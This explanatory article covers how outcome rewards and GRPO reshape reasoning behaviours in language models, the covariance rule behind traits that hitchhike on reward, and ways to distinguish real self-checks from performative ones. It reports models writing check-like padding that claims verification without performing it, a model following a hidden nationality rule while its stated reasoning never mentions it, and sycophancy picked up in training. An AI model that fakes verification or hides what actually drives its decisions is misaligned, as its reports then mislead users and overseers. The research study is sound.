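# Rewarding reasoning behaviours in language models, and whether checking can be rewarded without rewarding length

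## What is a reasoning behaviour, and how does a reward change it?

A reasoning behaviour is a recurring kind of step in the text a language model writes while working towards an answer, such as testing a result or dropping a failed attempt. Developers use reinforcement learning to change how often such steps occur. The model writes responses, a scoring rule gives each one a number, called the reward, and an update to the model makes high-scoring responses more probable. For mathematics and code, the score usually depends only on the final answer. *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of training as an integral stage in building reasoning models, and names Qwen-3.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and OLMo 3 among the openly downloadable models that rely on it.

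Checking means that the model tests its own result or a step in its reasoning. Each check takes text, so a reward that increases checking may do so by making the model write more text of every kind.

### One problem, three responses

*Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on training language models, uses the example of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The answer is 77. Here are three ways a model might reach it.

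- The bare response: "The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. Adding them one at a time gives 5, 10, 17, 28, 41, 58 and 77. The answer is 77."
- The checked response has the same working, and then, before the answer: "In a different order, 11 + 19 = 30, 13 + 17 = 30 and 2 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 17, which also makes 77."
- The padded response has the same working, and then, before the answer: "Wait, let me double-check that. I went through the primes carefully and the addition looks right, so I have verified the result."

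The working in each case is the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards its answer. The length of a response is its number of tokens, the word pieces a model reads and writes. The checked and padded responses are both longer than the bare one, but only the check can reveal an error in the sum. If the model had forgotten to carry in the last addition and reached 67, the regrouped sum would still come to 77, and the two totals wouldn't match. The padded sentences could be the same after either total.

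Verbosity is length that an editor could remove without making the answer less accurate or the check less able to find an error. All of the padding is verbosity, but the regrouped sum is not, because it could have caught a slip, even though deleting it here would leave the correct answer of 77 unchanged. Length can be counted from the text, but measuring verbosity requires knowing what would have happened without the words, and sometimes what would have happened had the model gone wrong earlier. Lambert's practical test is whether extra tokens improve performance; if they don't, "it is just wasted energy". Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that their model still reasons at excessive length about simple questions.

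### The behaviours that researchers count

The usual list of behaviours has four entries and comes from Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They worked mainly with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines some numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to hit a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On that puzzle the four behaviours might look like this:

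| Behaviour | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Tests a final or intermediate result against what the problem requires | "30 − 25 + 3 is 8, and 8 × 4 is 32, which matches the target." |
| Backtracking | Drops a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point | "30 + 25 is 55, far too high, so I go back and subtract instead." |
| Subgoal setting | Proposes an intermediate result to aim for | "First I need to make 8 out of 30, 25 and 3." |
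| Backward chaining | Works from the desired result towards the given numbers | "32 is 8 × 4, so the other three numbers must make 8." |

The categories overlap. The example of backward chaining ends by setting a subgoal, and the example of backtracking includes a small check ("far too high") that prompts the model to backtrack.

Gandhi and colleagues counted the behaviours by giving each response to another language model, GPT-4o-mini, along with examples of a behaviour, and asking it for the number of distinct occurrences. This works for behaviour that is explicit in the text. Late in training, one of their models stopped writing remarks like "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it hit the target. Gandhi and colleagues still regard this as implicit checking, but the text no longer contains any evaluations to count.

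### Training on the final answer

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) expresses this as a reward of zero at every token before the last and R(x, y) at the last, where x is the question and y is the complete response. Other schemes give a score at the end of each reasoning step or at every token.

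A program outside the model computes the outcome reward from the final answer alone, not from the reasoning the model wrote before it. For a maths question, the model puts its final answer in a marked box, and the program extracts the contents and compares them with the known answer. In Lambert's example, the reward is 1 if the extracted number equals 77. For code, the program runs the model's solution against test cases.

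Papers commonly call this outside program a "verifier", which is confusing because they also call the model's own checking "verification" or "self-verification". Guo and colleagues use both senses in adjoining sentences. They credit "a reliable verifier" for the success of their training, then list "self-verification" among the behaviours that emerged from it. "Answer grader" is a clearer name for the outside program. It has the correct answer, uses none of the model's tokens and plays no part when people later use the model. The model has to check its own work without the correct answer, and uses tokens each time it does so.

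One round of training has four steps.

1. The model writes several responses to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens so that the responses differ. Guo and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions per round.
2. The answer grader scores the final answer of each response.
3. The training algorithm works out each response's advantage, which is how much better it scored than the other responses to the same question.
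4. An update to the model's parameters raises the probability of every token in the responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one.

The updated model then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats. Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by this method alone, for 10,400 rounds.

Their algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, had introduced a year earlier. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is its reward minus the group mean μ, divided by the group's standard deviation σ:

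$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a group contains four responses to the question about primes. The first two are the checked response and the padded response, which both end in 77. The third is a bare response that has a carrying error and ends in 67. The fourth counts 1 as a prime, checks the total by regrouping the numbers, gets the same total, and ends in 78. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5, and each reward differs from it by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

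These round numbers come from dividing by G when calculating the standard deviation. Dividing by G − 1, the other common convention, shrinks them to about ±0.87, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the quality of the estimate. The mix of right and wrong answers matters more. If only one of the four responses is right, its advantage is about +1.73 and each wrong response gets about −0.58, so a rare success moves the model further than a common one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the group contributes nothing.

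The advantage then goes into the quantity that the update tries to increase. In the version that *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) sets out, each token of response i contributes the smaller of two products:

$$\min(\rho A_i,\ \bar{\rho} A_i)$$

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the response. The barred ρ is the same ratio clipped to stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where the developers choose ε. The algorithm averages the contributions over the tokens of each response, then over the G responses, then over many questions. When the advantage is positive, a token's contribution grows with ρ, so the update makes the token more probable; a negative advantage makes it less probable. The clip limits how much the average can gain from moving any one token's probability, which keeps a single round from changing the model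 too much. Many versions also add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The details of these formulas have side effects, including a bias in GRPO that can favour longer responses.

A_i has the same value for every token of a response, so GRPO treats the entire response as one action, as Lambert's lectures describe it. In the group of four, "Wait, let me double-check that" therefore gets the same +1 as "11 + 19 = 30". The response that ended in 78 contains a real check, which the model carried out correctly. But the check only added the same numbers in a different order, which cannot reveal that one of them should not be there, so the answer stayed wrong and the check got −1 with the rest of the response. The reward does not measure any behaviour directly, but it makes every behaviour in a high-scoring response more likely and every behaviour in a low-scoring response less likely.

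Over many questions, some of these accidents should cancel out. A check that catches slips will appear more often in right responses than in wrong ones, so training will make it more likely overall. Padding unrelated to getting the answer right should become no more likely on average. Lambert describes the training as raising the likelihood of "behaviors that are correlated with correct answers", and the correlation is enough even if the behaviour doesn't help produce those answers. If a model tends to pad in the same responses in which it checks, padding will therefore become more likely too.

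Some algorithms try to assign credit more finely, so that different tokens can receive different advantages. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies, does this by training another model to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. The DeepSeek-AI Team (2025) argues in the supplement to the DeepSeek-R1 paper that this prediction becomes harder as chains of thought grow, because a model that reconsiders its work may later contradict what it wrote earlier. For example, an unfinished response that contains a mistake may lead to a wrong answer, or the model may soon check its work and correct the mistake.

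### What an outcome reward did to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning behaviour changed substantially under a reward that did not score the content of its reasoning. Guo and colleagues started from a base model, skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples, and rewarded only correct answers and the use of tags around the reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses grew longer throughout training, and Guo and colleagues report that the model increasingly checked its work, reconsidered it (which they call reflection) and explored alternative approaches.

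The DeepSeek-AI Team's numerical evidence for the change in behaviour is a count of markers, words that researchers take as signs of reflection. Three people drew up a list of ten, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". The team reports that the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between rounds 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after round 8,000.

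A rise in the count need not mean that reflection took up a larger share of the text, because longer responses have room for more of every word. At about round 8,200, Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum length of a response from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they say that response length jumped at that point. Some of the late surge in "wait" may come from the longer limit. The padded answer to the question about primes would also add two or three words to the count without any checking.

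The reward also did not create these behaviours from nothing. Gandhi and colleagues, who compared a model that checked its work before training with one that rarely did, observe that reinforcement learning "can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful trajectories". A trajectory is one complete response. If the model never writes a check, there is no check to reinforce. The DeepSeek-AI Team acknowledge that the training data for the base model behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and a significant volume of worked reasoning.

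### Adding a term to the reward

Developers can reward a behaviour directly, whether or not it correlates with correct answers, by adding an auxiliary reward term to the outcome reward. Guo and colleagues did this for a different property of the text, the consistency of its language. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so when they trained its successor, DeepSeek-R1, they added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. The DeepSeek-AI Team tested the term on a smaller model, whose language stayed consistent with the term but grew steadily more mixed without it. Adding the term maintained accuracy in mathematics and slightly reduced it in coding.

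A reward term can therefore change the chain of thought, sometimes with a drawback. A program can easily identify the language of a word, but checking is much harder to reward. The program has to distinguish a real check, such as regrouping a sum, from a sentence claiming that the model has double-checked, and the sentence is usually easier to write. We still need to find out whether a reward term can make a model check its work more, in the sense of catching more of its errors, and whether the same term makes the model more verbose. Longer responses alone would not show verbosity, because real checks take tokens too.

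## Why does rewarding one behaviour also change others?

If a model tends to pad the same responses in which it checks, rewarding checking also increases padding. For a small update, the size of this side effect depends on how much padding and reward vary together (their covariance).

### The covariance rule

Take one question, and suppose the model can give any of a fixed list of responses. Response y has probability p(y) and earns reward r(y). An idealised update multiplies each probability by exp(ηr(y)), where η is a small step size, and divides by a total Z so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

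$$p'(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}}{Z}$$

*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives an update of this form for natural policy gradient, a training method that measures each step by the change in probabilities rather than in parameters. GRPO only approximates this update.

When η is small, exp(ηr) is close to 1 + ηr, and Z is close to 1 + ηr̄, where r̄ is the average reward. The update then becomes

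$$p'(y) \approx p(y)\,[1 + \eta\,(r(y) - \bar r)]$$

Responses with above-average reward gain probability, and the rest lose it. Now let s(y) be any trait that someone can measure in a response, such as its number of tokens, or a score of 1 if it contains a check and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying both sides by s(y), adding up over all responses and subtracting the old average gives the change in the average trait:

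$$\Delta \bar s \approx \eta \sum_y p(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)\,s(y) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r, s)$$

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if they tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The formula does not depend on whether the trait helped to earn the reward. It also applies to each question separately, so if hard questions get longer answers, this alone does not make training favour longer or shorter answers.

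George Price published the same result in 1970 as a description of natural selection, and biologists have used it since. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives it for language models and calls a trait that changes in this way a hitchhiker. The paper compares hitchhiking to a Soviet experiment in which Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and floppy ears and spotted coats also appeared within a few generations.

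Their version of the equation is exact because it does not assume any particular update. They define ω(y) as the probability of a response after the update divided by its probability before, and show that the average trait changes by Cov(ω, s), plus a second term for any change in the trait scores themselves. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls these two parts selection, which is change caused by shifts in frequency, and transmission, which is all other change. For a trait of the text, transmission is zero because a response that contains a check contains it whichever version of the model wrote it.

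### A worked example

The following numbers are constructed, not measured. Suppose the model has four types of response to a question:

| Contains a check? | Length (thousands of tokens) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 0.4 |
| No | 3 | 0.1 |
| Yes | 2 | 0.1 |
| Yes | 4 | 0.4 |

Half the responses contain a check, and the mean length is 2.5 thousand tokens. The average of check times length is 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.8, and subtracting 0.5 × 2.5 gives a covariance of 0.55. The variance of a trait, its covariance with itself, is 0.25 for checking and 1.85 for length.

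Suppose the developers give a reward of 1 for a check and nothing for anything else, with a step size of 0.1. The checking rate rises by 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, from 50% to 52.5%. Mean length rises by 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055 thousand tokens, or 55 tokens, although no one rewarded length. Calculating the update without the approximation gives almost the same increases, 0.02498 and 54.95 tokens.

Some of the extra length comes from the checks themselves. The table is consistent with a model whose checks always take 1,000 tokens and which also writes 2,000 tokens of other text in 80% of checked responses and 20% of unchecked ones. In that case, 25 of the 55 extra tokens come from checks and 30 from the other text. Rewarding checks increases the other text whether it is useful working or padding.

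### A penalty that cancels the effect on length

Developers could try to hold length steady by subtracting a penalty of λ for every thousand tokens. Covariances add up across the terms of a reward, so the change in mean length is now

$$\eta\,[\mathrm{Cov}(\text{check}, \text{length}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{length})]$$

This is zero when λ = 0.55/1.85, about 0.30. But the penalty also falls on checked responses, which are longer on average, and so it works against the bonus. The checking rate now rises by 0.1 × (0.25 − 0.297 × 0.55), or about 0.0086, where before it rose by 0.025. About 35% of the push towards checking is left. In general the share left is

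$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{check}, \text{length})^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{check})\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{length})} = 1 - \rho^2$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two traits, here about 0.81.

The rewards for the four types of response explain the loss. With the penalty, a long checked response scores −0.19 and a short unchecked one scores −0.30. These two types make up 80% of what the model writes, and their rewards are now almost the same. A short checked response scores 0.41 and a long unchecked one −0.89. Three quarters of the remaining shift in probability is from long unchecked responses to short checked ones, though these two types make up only 20% of the total. In them, checking and brevity are either both present or both absent, and the model can learn to separate the two traits only from examples like these.

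Such examples become rarer as the traits become more correlated. The table below keeps the same four types and 50% checking rate, and changes only how often the two rare types occur.

| Responses that are short with a check or long without one | Correlation of checking with length | Push towards checking left at constant length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 80% |
| 20% | 0.81 | 35% |
| 10% | 0.91 | 18% |
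| 2% | 0.98 | 4% |
| 0% | 1 | none |

Sampling makes the problem worse. If 10% of responses are short and include checking, a group of 16 will contain at least one about 81% of the time. If only 1% are, the figure is about 15%, so most groups contain no such response for the update to reinforce.

The same arithmetic applies in plant breeding. *Fully efficient, two-stage analysis of multi-environment trials with directional dominance* analyses potato data in which high yield had a correlation of 0.57 with late maturity, which growers don't want. Breeders can use a restricted selection index, which weights traits so that selection leaves a chosen trait unchanged. Evolutionary biologists call the proportion of a trait's variance that is independent of other traits its autonomy. For two traits, the formula for autonomy in *Evaluating the Evolvability of Paranthropus Cranial Morphology in Relation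 to Feeding Biomechanics* reduces to 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between them.

Multiplying both the bonus and the penalty by 2.9 would restore the original push toward checking and still keep length constant. However, the two terms would then outweigh the reward of 1 for a correct answer. A short checked response with a wrong answer would score about 1.17, while a short unchecked response with the right answer would score about 0.14. GRPO also rescales the summed reward within each group, which changes the size of the push again. If right answers tend to be longer than wrong ones, the outcome reward also favours length, and a penalty of 0.30 will no longer cancel the total push on length.

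Keeping length constant also means that extra checks displace other text in the response. A check takes a minimum number of tokens, 1,000 in this example, so the extra checks add 8.6 tokens to the average response, and 8.6 tokens of other text must be removed. This is an improvement if the removed text is padding, but if it is reasoning the model needs, the penalty may lead to more checks and fewer correct answers.

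A more precise penalty would apply only to the 2,000 tokens of other text. In the constructed example, a penalty of 0.6 on each response that contains them keeps their frequency constant and leaves 64% of the push towards checking. Mean length then rises by 16 tokens, all of them in checks. The correlation to overcome is only 0.6, because the penalty no longer counts the check's own tokens. But applying it would require a program that can distinguish the check from the rest of the response.

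### How well the rule describes real training

Soubki and colleagues tested their equation on sycophancy, which was not part of the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from a supposed user, and only correct answers earned reward. They measured sycophancy as how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested a different wrong option.

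Models whose training hints were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. The effect of hints ended near zero when the training hints were right 25% of the time (chance level with four options) or 10% of the time, and when there were no hints in training. Soubki and colleagues added up their covariance estimates over 100 updates and came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition, on a scale where 1 means the model always copies the hint.

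Another test tracked 15 features of a model's internal activity while it trained on grade-school maths problems. The estimated and measured changes at each update had a correlation of 0.98. Features that were correlated with right answers before training generally rose, and those correlated with wrong answers generally fell. But the features levelled off after three to five of the 20 updates, while the model's accuracy kept improving. A covariance measured at the start of training therefore predicted the direction of the change but not its eventual size.

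These close matches are evidence for the exact equation, which needs the model's probabilities after the update. Soubki and colleagues call it a means of accounting, not a forecast. Predicting the change from the reward requires an assumption about how the update works, and the evidence for such predictions is weaker. *No Free Lunch* (2025) derives one for entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over different responses. It predicts that the change in entropy should be −η times the covariance between a response's log-probability and its advantage. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared similar token-by-token predictions with the changes measured during training and found generally small correlations. The paper suggests that this is because the theory assumes a simpler optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients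 into parameter changes, than the one used in practice.

The choice of update can make a large difference even in the four-response example. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that under ordinary gradient ascent, each score changes in proportion to the response's advantage multiplied by its current probability. The scores of common responses therefore change more for the same advantage. Each percentage point of added checking now adds about 28 tokens of length, up from 22 under the idealised update. With the penalty of 0.30, which held length constant under the idealised update, each percentage point still adds about 13 tokens.

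A neural network doesn't have a separate score for each response. All responses depend on the same parameters, so reinforcing one changes the probability of others. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) gives the formula for a group of G responses:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y_i \mid x) = \eta \sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j\,\langle g_i, g_j\rangle$$

Here π(y_i | x) is the model's probability of response i, A_j is the advantage of response j, and g_i and g_j are the gradients, the directions to move the parameters to make each response more probable. The inner product ⟨g_i, g_j⟩ is large when the same parameter changes make both responses more probable. A reward for regrouping a sum could make "let me double-check that" more likely, even in responses where no regrouping follows, if the two depend on similar parameters. This shared dependence can also be useful, since it lets a model that learned to check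 one kind of problem check another.

Covariances also change during training, so a fixed penalty gradually misses its target. After 30 repeats of the idealised update with the bonus alone, the checking rate reaches 95% and mean length about 3,500 tokens. With the bonus and the penalty of 0.30, checking reaches 77%, and mean length, which hardly moved at first, falls to about 2,400 tokens. Short checked responses have become common, which weakens the link between checking and length, so the original penalty is now too strong. If the updates continued indefinitely, the model would write only short checked responses of 2,000 tokens. This would completely separate checking from length, which looked hard to achieve at the first step, but only because the model could already write such responses.

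### Vestigial reasoning

When a behaviour's covariance with the reward falls to zero, the reward stops changing how often the behaviour occurs, and it stays at about the level it has reached. The blog post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* uses this idea to explain why chains of thought contain text that doesn't help the model reach its answer. Early in training, a way of reasoning may appear more often in responses that earn reward. The model may later learn to get the answer straight from the question. The written reasoning then no longer affects the reward, so training doesn't remove it. The post compares this text to a vestigial organ, which remains after it has lost its use.

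Most of the direct evidence comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, in which Arditi and colleagues report a small, preliminary experiment on loan applications. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to write out its reasoning and then approve or reject each applicant. The reward followed a hidden rule of approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. After training, the model's decisions matched the rule about 99.5% of the time, but its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. It discussed income, age and employment, and could call the same small deficit minor for a Canadian and worrying for an American.

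For the blog post, Arditi then made the trained model give its recommendation without reasoning first. It still followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original instructions, and 81.3% with instructions that asked only for a recommendation. Guessing would give about 50%. Arditi concludes that the model mostly doesn't need the reasoning, and that the unfamiliar format explains the drop from 99.5%.

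A different test by Arditi and colleagues counts against the strongest interpretation of that result. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, switched the applicant's nationality in the prompt, kept the reasoning and asked for a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. They would have flipped if they had depended on the nationality in the prompt instead of the reasoning. So it is fair to call the reasoning vestigial only in the sense that the model could often follow the rule without it. The model still relied on the reasoning when it was there.

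Varying the hidden rule gives more direct support for the covariance account. Arditi and colleagues also trained models on rules about gender, age, education, occupation and net income. Before training on each rule, they measured how strongly the model's explicit use of that attribute correlated with correct answers. Training tended to make the model cite the attribute more often when the correlation was positive and less often when it was negative. Most of the changes were small, and another language model judged whether a piece of reasoning used the attribute, which was often ambiguous.

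All of this comes from one model and a task that needs no intermediate steps. In a long proof, a model that skips the working will usually get the answer wrong, so the working still covaries with the reward. The post's author expects some unnecessary steps to persist even there. Checking could persist in the same way, with a model still regrouping its sums long after it has stopped making addition mistakes.

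A commenter on the post doubted that useless reasoning would last under a length penalty, and the post's author agreed that a penalty would probably remove it. Each token would then lower the reward, so text that doesn't otherwise raise the reward would have a negative covariance with it. The author expects that the model would eventually write no reasoning at all in the loan task.

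## How can a real check be told from text that looks like one?

The padded response to the question about primes contains the words "double-check" and "verified", while the response that really tests the sum contains neither. A reader can tell them apart in seconds, but researchers who study thousands of long responses need a rule that a program or another model can apply. The rules in use range from counting words to altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

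### Counting markers

Counting markers such as "wait" is easy, but it would rank those two responses in the wrong order, which matters if a reward ever depends on the count. Sea AI Lab's *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* found reflection in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, before any reinforcement learning. Some of it corrected a wrong answer and some only confirmed a right one. The lab calls reflection that doesn't improve the solution "superficial self-reflection".

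A marker is better evidence that the model is unsure than that it is testing anything. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared three reasoning models' immediate guesses, made without reasoning, with the answers they reached after reasoning. When the guesses were far from the reasoned answer, responses were 21% to 43% longer and contained many more markers. The reasoning up to the first answer was about the same length either way, so harder questions don't seem to explain the difference. Dang and colleagues then deleted the question from one model's prompt as soon as the model had reached an answer. The text after that point shrank by 31% to 53%, and accuracy stayed about the same.

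### Having a model label the steps

A language model that reads each step in context can separate kinds of reflection that share the same markers. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) split responses from four models into lines and asked GPT-5 to label each one. Reflection often made up a third or more of the lines. GPT-5 then sorted the reflection into rethinking, where the model changes its strategy or assumptions, and rechecking, where it tests a result it already has. In Qwen3-8B, rechecks were about 40% to 58% of reflections, depending on the set of problems. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks found no error and changed nothing.

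This method covers checks on intermediate results, which a comparison of final answers misses. But GPT-5 was instructed to count a line as reflection only if it explicitly refers to the model's own reasoning, and not if it mainly performs a calculation. "Let me double-check that" clearly qualifies, but the regrouped sum might not, because it is plain arithmetic. The labels also record whether a recheck found an error, but if it found none, they don't show whether it could have.

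### Recording whether the answer changes

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, compared the answers themselves. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models. The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the AMC (another American competition), Olympiad Bench and MATH-500, the easiest of the five. A language model picked out every line that stated a candidate answer, meaning an answer the model could have submitted. An answer grader marked each candidate right or wrong. Kang and colleagues call the text between two successive candidates a reflection, and they class it by what happens to the answer:

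- A reflection is confirmatory if the answer stays right, or if the same wrong answer comes back.
- It is corrective if a wrong answer gives way to a right one.
- It is neither if a right answer becomes wrong, or if one wrong answer replaces another.

Over 90% of the reflections were confirmatory. Corrective ones were mostly under 2%. The table gives each model's averages over the five benchmarks.

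| Model | Accuracy of first candidate | Accuracy of final answer | Tokens up to first candidate | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 8,692 | 2,240 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 5,061 | 894 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 6,149 | 1,259 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 7,918 | 3,305 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 7,900 | 2,633 |
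| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 3,763 | 1,005 |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 9,465 | 6,477 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 7,189 | 3,114 |

Kang and colleagues report that accuracy rises by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points after the first candidate answer, and that 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens come after it. (The averages in the table give a somewhat lower share, 15% to 41%.) Qwen3-8B uses about 9,750 tokens per right answer up to the first candidate, and about 94,000 tokens after it for each additional right answer. The gain looks larger relative to the number of errors, since the final answers contain 7% to 19% fewer errors than the first candidates.

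Some of the text a model writes after its first candidate answer is useful. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at that point, it used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%.

"Confirmatory" covers a lot of text that isn't really a check. Under the extraction instructions, every restatement counted as a candidate, including the final boxed answer. Even the bare response about primes, which reaches 77 and then adds "The answer is 77", could count as containing a confirmatory reflection. The regrouped sum and the padding would be in the same class. Reviewers approved 94% of the 426 extracted candidates they examined, but they saw only what the extractor had found, so the review doesn't show how many candidates it missed.

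A stricter definition gives a similar result. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) counted a sentence only if the model reached an answer there and could plausibly have stopped. They studied three 32-billion-parameter models on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Between 84% and 89% of the responses proposed just one answer, but stated it five to nine times on average. They kept only responses that finished within 32,768 tokens, which excludes the longest ones, where changes of answer may be more common.

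Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the first candidate answer rose by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution of later text rose by only 0.1 and 0.3. In a separate experiment, they trained models to imitate worked solutions cut off after either the first or the sixth candidate. Models trained on the longer solutions wrote 5,636 more tokens after their first candidate and were 4.05 points more accurate, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Training on solutions that correct a wrong answer did not make the models any better at correcting their own. Accuracy can therefore rise along with the amount of text that looks like checking, even if the checks catch hardly any more errors.

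### Following the model's probability for its answer

A model can become more or less sure of an answer without changing it. To detect this, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured the probability of the correct answer at the end of each step. They used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal activity into probabilities for its next token. They call a step "confabulated" if the text goes on after the model has in effect settled on its answer. Of 1,704 such steps in 314 cases, 90.1% changed the probability by less than 0.001, and the answer the model favoured never changed. Li and colleagues conclude that the steps were empty continuation and not active checking.

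Much of this result follows from their rule for selecting the steps. A step qualified only if the probability changed by less than 0.02. A check that uncovered an error would normally change the probability by more than that, so it would normally be excluded. The average probability in the selected steps was 0.851, and at that level a change of less than 0.02 cannot put a different answer ahead. But the rule does not require the changes to be as small as they were. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 0.02, only 5% would fall below 0.001.

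Tiny changes in probability are hard to interpret near certainty. A rise from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds only 0.0009 to the probability of being right, but makes the odds about ten times better.

The rule also required a mismatch between the model's activity and its text. Either the probability was above 0.3 and the text had not yet stated the correct answer, or the text had stated it and the probability was lower. Since the average probability was 0.851, most of the selected steps must have come before the text stated the answer, so they largely work towards an answer rather than check one already given. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to the right answer from the first step, then calculates the average speeds of five runners to find the fastest. The arithmetic is valid, and a reader would need to see it.

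Most cases in which the model had settled on a wrong answer also drop out, because the probability of the correct answer is low and the text doesn't state it, so there is no mismatch. But these are the only cases in which a check could correct the answer.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens may register the model's commitment to a particular token rather than whether it has solved the problem. In another of the examples, the probability is still 0.00 after the model has derived the inequality that gives a minimum of 16, and it jumps to 1.00 at the next step, where the model writes that the minimum is 16.

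### Changing a step to see whether the answer moves

Stronger evidence comes from altering the text. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, made small random changes to the numbers in a step and measured how far the model's probability for its original answer moved. They did this with the earlier steps intact, and again with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too. Their True-Thinking Score averages the two effects:

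$$\mathrm{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

Each Δ is the probability with the original step minus the probability with the changed step.

Altering the earlier steps is especially useful for studying checks. If the working already arrives at 77, even a sound check adds little. Suppose someone changes the running total to end at 80 but leaves the regrouped sum unchanged. If the model then answers 77, it has used the regrouped sum, and if it answers 80, it has ignored it. Zhao and colleagues show one real case of each.

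Zhao and colleagues call steps with almost no effect decorative. On MATH, a set of competition problems, more than 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. Most of these low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved the accuracy of another model, Nemotron3-Super-120B, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Zhao and colleagues suggest the score as a possible reward but leave that to future work.

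A high score shows that the model used something in the step, but not that it checked anything. It may have copied the 77. The score also ignores the direction of each effect, so a step that misleads the model counts as much as one that helps. And the model must answer immediately after the step, so it can't go on to notice that the two totals disagree and add the numbers again.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* tests more directly whether models notice errors. It compares how often partly trained versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models, caught errors planted in the reasoning and how often they caught their own, across six datasets. The models caught at least one planted error in 231 of 240 combinations of version and dataset, but at least one of their own in only 154. Catching a planted error is therefore weak evidence that a model will catch its own.

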